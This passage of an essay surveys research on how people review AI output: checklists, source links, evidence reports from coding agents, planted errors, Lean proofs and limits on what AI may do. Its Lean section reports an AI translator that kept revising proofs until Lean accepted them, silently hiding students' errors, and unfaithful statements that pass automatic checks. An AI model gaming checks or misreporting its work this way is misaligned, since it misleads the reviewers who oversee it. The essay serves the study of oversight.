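Guides to reviewing AI-generated code often recommend a checklist. Real Python's *How to Review AI-Generated Python Code Efficiently* advises developers to establish what the code should do, run automated checks, and then read with a plan instead of from top to bottom. Its list of common problems includes made-up packages, hidden errors and security weaknesses. This advice is sensible, but the guide doesn't present it as an experimental finding.

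Experiments on human-written code suggest that telling reviewers what to focus on helps more than giving them a checklist. In *Less is More*, Larissa Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, mostly experienced developers, to review code containing a vulnerability. Asking them to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to find it. Adding a security checklist did not significantly improve detection further, even when it was tailored to the vulnerability. Giving the instruction takes little effort, but reviewers can focus on only a few things at once, and someone has to choose them.

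Smaller changes address a simpler problem, fading attention. In *First Come First Served*, Enrico Fregnan and colleagues (2022) planted two defects in different files and varied their order. The odds of finding one defect were 64% lower when its file came last instead of first, but order made no difference for the other. In an older study of 2,500 reviews at Cisco, reviewers found fewer defects per line in large changes. The study, published by a company that sells review software, led to the common advice to review no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time. The lower rate could also arise if large changes contained more routine code.

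These studies all used code written by people, so they can't show how much the same habits help with AI-written changes. A 400-line limit would do little for many teams. At the company that doubled its output, the typical pull request was already far smaller, and the main problem was their number. Splitting a large change into many small ones can make review harder, because a duplicated function or a poor overall design may be visible only when the pieces are side by side.

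### Sources, doubtful passages and evidence

Linking each claim to its source helps because it makes checking quicker, and people skip checks that take too long. In a medical note, clicking on a dose could play the part of the recording where the doctor mentioned it. A link to a full hour of audio would save much less time.

A link helps only if the reviewer follows it and the source supports the claim. Nelson Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* that only 74.5% of the citations in AI search results supported the sentence they were attached to. Today's tools may do better, but a row of links can still make unsupported text look well researched. Links from the draft to its sources also can't lead a reviewer to something the draft left out. To find omissions, the reviewer needs links from each important fact in the source to its place in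 the draft.

Lijo's test of an AI model that checked business briefs shows how much catching errors depends on opening the source. When the model could look up only one figure in the company filings, it caught a third of the planted errors. When it looked up all nine, it caught all of them. It looked up fewer figures when told that errors were rare, even with an added instruction to treat claims about the drafts' track record as unverified. People may respond differently, but this is another reason to ask for specific checks instead of general caution.

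Marking uncertain passages can help reviewers spend their time where errors are most likely. Sofia Spatharioti and colleagues (2023) had people use an AI search tool to choose between products, and found that colour-coding the less reliable information substantially increased how often they spotted mistakes. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers AI-written code with some parts highlighted. Highlighting the parts that programmers were most likely to change made the work faster and the edits better targeted, but highlighting the parts to which the model had given a low probability didn't help.

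The choice of what to mark is therefore crucial. Marking whatever the model is uncertain about can flag something trivial, such as a variable's name, and miss a wrong drug dose that the model gave with confidence. Reviewers may also check unmarked text less carefully, as the developers with AI review comments did when they overlooked problems elsewhere.

For coding agents, the equivalent of a source link is evidence of what the agent did. *Software Delegation Contracts* (Schmalbach, 2026) compared ordinary requests with detailed written assignments that specified the agent's task, limits and the evidence it had to return. With the detailed assignments, the share of reports that listed the changed files with reasons rose from 7% to 93%, and the share that stated known limitations from 0% to 80%. The detailed assignments used 13% more tokens (the units of text that models process) and took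 38% longer.

The reviewers, all AI models, rated the evidence as better in 22 of 30 comparisons and worse in none. But every agent had completed its task correctly, so the experiment couldn't test whether better evidence helps anyone catch a faulty change. A fuller report also contains more statements that could be false. Having the software attach test results and file lists automatically would be safer than relying on the agent to report them.

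### Planting errors on purpose

Studies plant errors to measure the catch rate, and airports use the same method every day to keep baggage screeners alert. Real bombs and guns are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback on whether they can spot them. A system called threat image projection inserts a stored image of a weapon into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, records whether the screener notices it, and gives feedback.

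Many countries require this practice. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that, under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum catch rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. At the European airport in the study, screeners caught 88% of the planted threats.

That figure probably overstates how many real weapons the screeners would catch. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the planted images and estimated that 34% looked unrealistic. Some weapons seemed to pass through another object, and others lay where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with a threat among loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a threat inside a bag. Screeners who learn to recognise bad fakes may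 score well without getting better at finding real weapons.

There is less evidence that planting errors improves detection than that it measures detection. *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection* (2020) cites earlier studies as showing that the practice makes screeners more vigilant, while Riz à Porta and colleagues consider better detection a plausible benefit but didn't test for it. Laboratory research offers some support. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues gave people short practice periods with many targets and full feedback, which helped them keep a suitable threshold for reporting a target when targets became rare again. The researchers found that rarity mainly changes this threshold, not the ability to see the target, so planted errors will probably increase false alarms as well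 as catches.

To use the method on AI output, an organisation would first have to make sure that no planted error takes effect. Unlike a fake gun on a screener's monitor, a wrong dose planted in a medical note could reach a patient. The software would have to hold the note after the doctor signs it, reveal the planted error, and restore the original text before anyone else can open it. It would also need to handle interruptions safely, such as the doctor closing the program halfway through.

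The planted errors would have to resemble the AI's real mistakes. For an AI scribe, that means halved doses and missing diagnoses as well as invented findings. They would need to include deletions because omissions were the only errors that every AI system in Litvak's test missed. The organisation would also need to count false alarms on correct drafts.

If a reviewer catches about half of planted errors, it takes roughly 96 of them to estimate that person's catch rate to within ten percentage points either way. At one per workday, that would take nearly five months. A group of ten clinicians tested at the same pace could estimate its average in two weeks, but would learn much less about any individual.

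Planting one error a day would also make faulty drafts more common. Someone who reads 20 drafts a day, 1% of them faulty, normally sees a faulty one about once a week. With the planted errors, about 6% of drafts would be faulty. That may keep the reviewer looking for errors, but finding and correcting the planted ones takes time that could have gone to real work.

Employers could also reward reviewers for catching planted errors. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, argues that as AI improves, organisations either pay too much for supervision or gradually lose it, because they treat oversight as a passive duty. A reviewer who finds no errors in a month may have been careful or inattentive, and planted errors can help show which. Naito suggests using them in periodic audits to detect when a heavier workload has begun to lower the catch rate.

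### When a machine can check the proof

Another approach is to reduce how much people have to check. In mathematics, for example, researchers can write a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language designed for this purpose. Lean checks every step. If it accepts the proof, and the author hasn't left gaps or added unproved assumptions, a reader doesn't need to check the steps.

Formal proof can greatly reduce how much a reader has to check. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) includes several theorems that are simple to state but whose proofs depend on a classification more than ten thousand pages long. If someone completed such a proof in Lean, a reader could trust it after checking the statement and its definitions. They would still have to check that the Lean statement is the theorem the mathematician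 meant.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives a small example based on the extreme value theorem, which says that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. For real numbers, a compact set is one that is bounded and includes its endpoints, such as all the numbers from 0 to 1. If K is the set and f the function, the theorem's conclusion is

∃x ∈ K such that ∀y ∈ K, f(y) ≤ f(x).

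In words, there is one point x where the function is at least as high as at every other point. Now suppose an AI system swaps the two halves:

∀y ∈ K, ∃x ∈ K such that f(y) ≤ f(x).

The swapped statement means only that for each point y there is some point x where the function is at least as high as it is at y. That is always true, because x can be y itself. Lean would accept a one-line proof, and a hurried reader might think Lean had confirmed the extreme value theorem. But the statement also holds for f(x) = x on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, where the function has no maximum.

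Leaving out the condition that K contains at least one point would be an easier mistake to discover. The theorem is false without that condition, since an empty set has no point where the maximum could occur, so nobody could complete a proof in Lean. Trying to prove a theorem therefore tends to expose a misstatement that makes it too strong, but one that makes it too weak can pass every automatic check.

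Mistakes in formal statements are common even in careful work. Browning and colleagues wrote Lean statements by hand for the main results of 50 recent papers in a leading journal and reviewed each one in depth. They then had AI models audit the statements. The audit found mistakes in 11 of the 50 that the human reviewers had missed. For seven other papers, it found that the published theorem itself lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. In one case, an inequality failed when a quantity equalled 1, because the logarithm of 1 is zero.

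Public collections have similar problems. By October 2026, FormalConjectures had 3,604 formal statements, and contributors had merged 511 fixes for misstatements, though some statements may have needed more than one fix. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found that 16 problems in a widely used benchmark were impossible to prove as written, for reasons such as missing brackets. Other statements in the benchmark were easier than the original problems.

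AI-written statements vary widely in quality. For *Paper2Lean* (2026), four experts checked 494 statements from 20 papers after Lean had accepted all the proofs. They judged 21 statements (about 4%) unfaithful, and these came from seven of the papers. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) reports a much smaller check, in which three of seven completed formalisations were unfaithful. One proved only half of a claim that two conditions were equivalent, and another left a gap in the central definition. In *M2F* (2026), human auditors checked statements from textbooks and found none that needed correcting.

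These counts could be too low, because human auditors also make mistakes. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) used Lean to show that a majority of its human reviewers had accepted at least three unfaithful statements.

A formal version can also hide the error a reviewer is looking for. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translated students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. Often a student had made a small mistake, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, and Lean couldn't process the step. The system then kept revising its translation until Lean accepted it, which silently corrected the mistake.

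*M2F*'s auditors checked statements by comparing their variables, assumptions and conclusions with the original text. A reviewer can also test special cases, as Browning and colleagues asked their AI auditors to do. Trying the swapped extreme value theorem on a set with no maximum would immediately expose the problem. These checks take expertise, but a theorem's statement is usually far shorter than its proof.

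The same approach works for software only as far as someone can write down exactly what the program must do. In the earlier example of the clinic's cancellation page, a machine could prove that the code enforces the 24-hour rule. A person would still have to notice that the rule wasn't what the clinic wanted, but that is easier to see in a one-line rule than in a thousand lines of code.

Writing the formal version takes a lot of work. Browning and colleagues spent ten months on their 50 statements and formalised none of the 74 papers they had rated hardest, often because Lean's library lacked the necessary definitions. Most of what people review, such as a doctor's assessment or a lawyer's argument, has no formal version.

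### Governing use instead of content

*The Two Boundaries* (2026) proposes shifting effort from judging AI output to controlling the ways an AI system can act in the world. It argues that questions such as whether a text is harmful or factually correct have no precise definition that software could apply reliably. A company could, for instance, let an agent propose changes to a database but give it no way to delete the database. That restriction would hold however convincing the agent's reasons sounded.

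Limits on what an AI system can do are valuable because they don't depend on anyone's attention. They work best when the harm comes from a particular action that software can block. A clinic can stop an AI scribe from sending prescriptions, but the scribe's purpose is to write notes that other doctors will act on, so someone still has to check those notes for errors such as a wrong dose.

An organisation can also restrict how much AI is used. *The Supervision Paradox* (Naito, 2026) argued that fields where errors do severe harm should use less generative AI as it becomes more capable, because it would produce more than the people legally responsible for the output could check. Naito's later proposal, Flow-by-Flow, limits how much work reaches reviewers without judging whether any of it is correct. It is meant for institutions that accept submissions from anyone, such as patent offices and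 scientific journals.

Reviewers can keep up only if the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one needs does not exceed the time they have. Hiring helps only for a while if the workload keeps compounding, since growth of 30% a year would offset a doubling of reviewers in about 2.6 years. Naito would therefore cap the hours spent on review and estimate the burden of each submission from things a computer can count, such as pages, claims and references. With equal weights, a patent application with twice the typical number of all three would score 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

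Ordinary submissions would go straight into the queue. Anyone who exceeded a personal allowance or the score threshold would have to prove their identity and then spend some of their own time on each extra submission. Naito uses a waiting room to show this is possible. With a base wait of two hours, a submission at eight times the threshold would require a 16-hour wait. He doesn't recommend the waiting room itself, because it would be hardest on disabled people, those who live far away and those who can't afford to miss work.

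In Naito's simulation, the scheme keeps the workload within capacity for a median of three years longer than only adding reviewers does. He chose the ranges for growth and evasion himself, since nobody has tried the scheme. Most of the advantage disappears if submitters learn to get around the score within about six years, and AI is good at rewriting a document to fit a page limit. The simpler parts of the proposal, a cap on review hours and a limit per person, are more robust. In October 2026, the preprint server arXiv introduced a limit of two submissions a month.

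Limiting the flow also makes some work wait or go elsewhere. In the median simulation, half of all demand still exceeds capacity by the tenth year. A journal can turn authors away, but a court can't easily refuse people who have a right to be heard, and a hospital can't cap the number of patients who need a note.

The scheme protects time for review, but its quality still depends on the reviewer. A clinician with ten drafts to sign instead of forty has more time to open the transcript, but still has to notice that the paracetamol dose is wrong.
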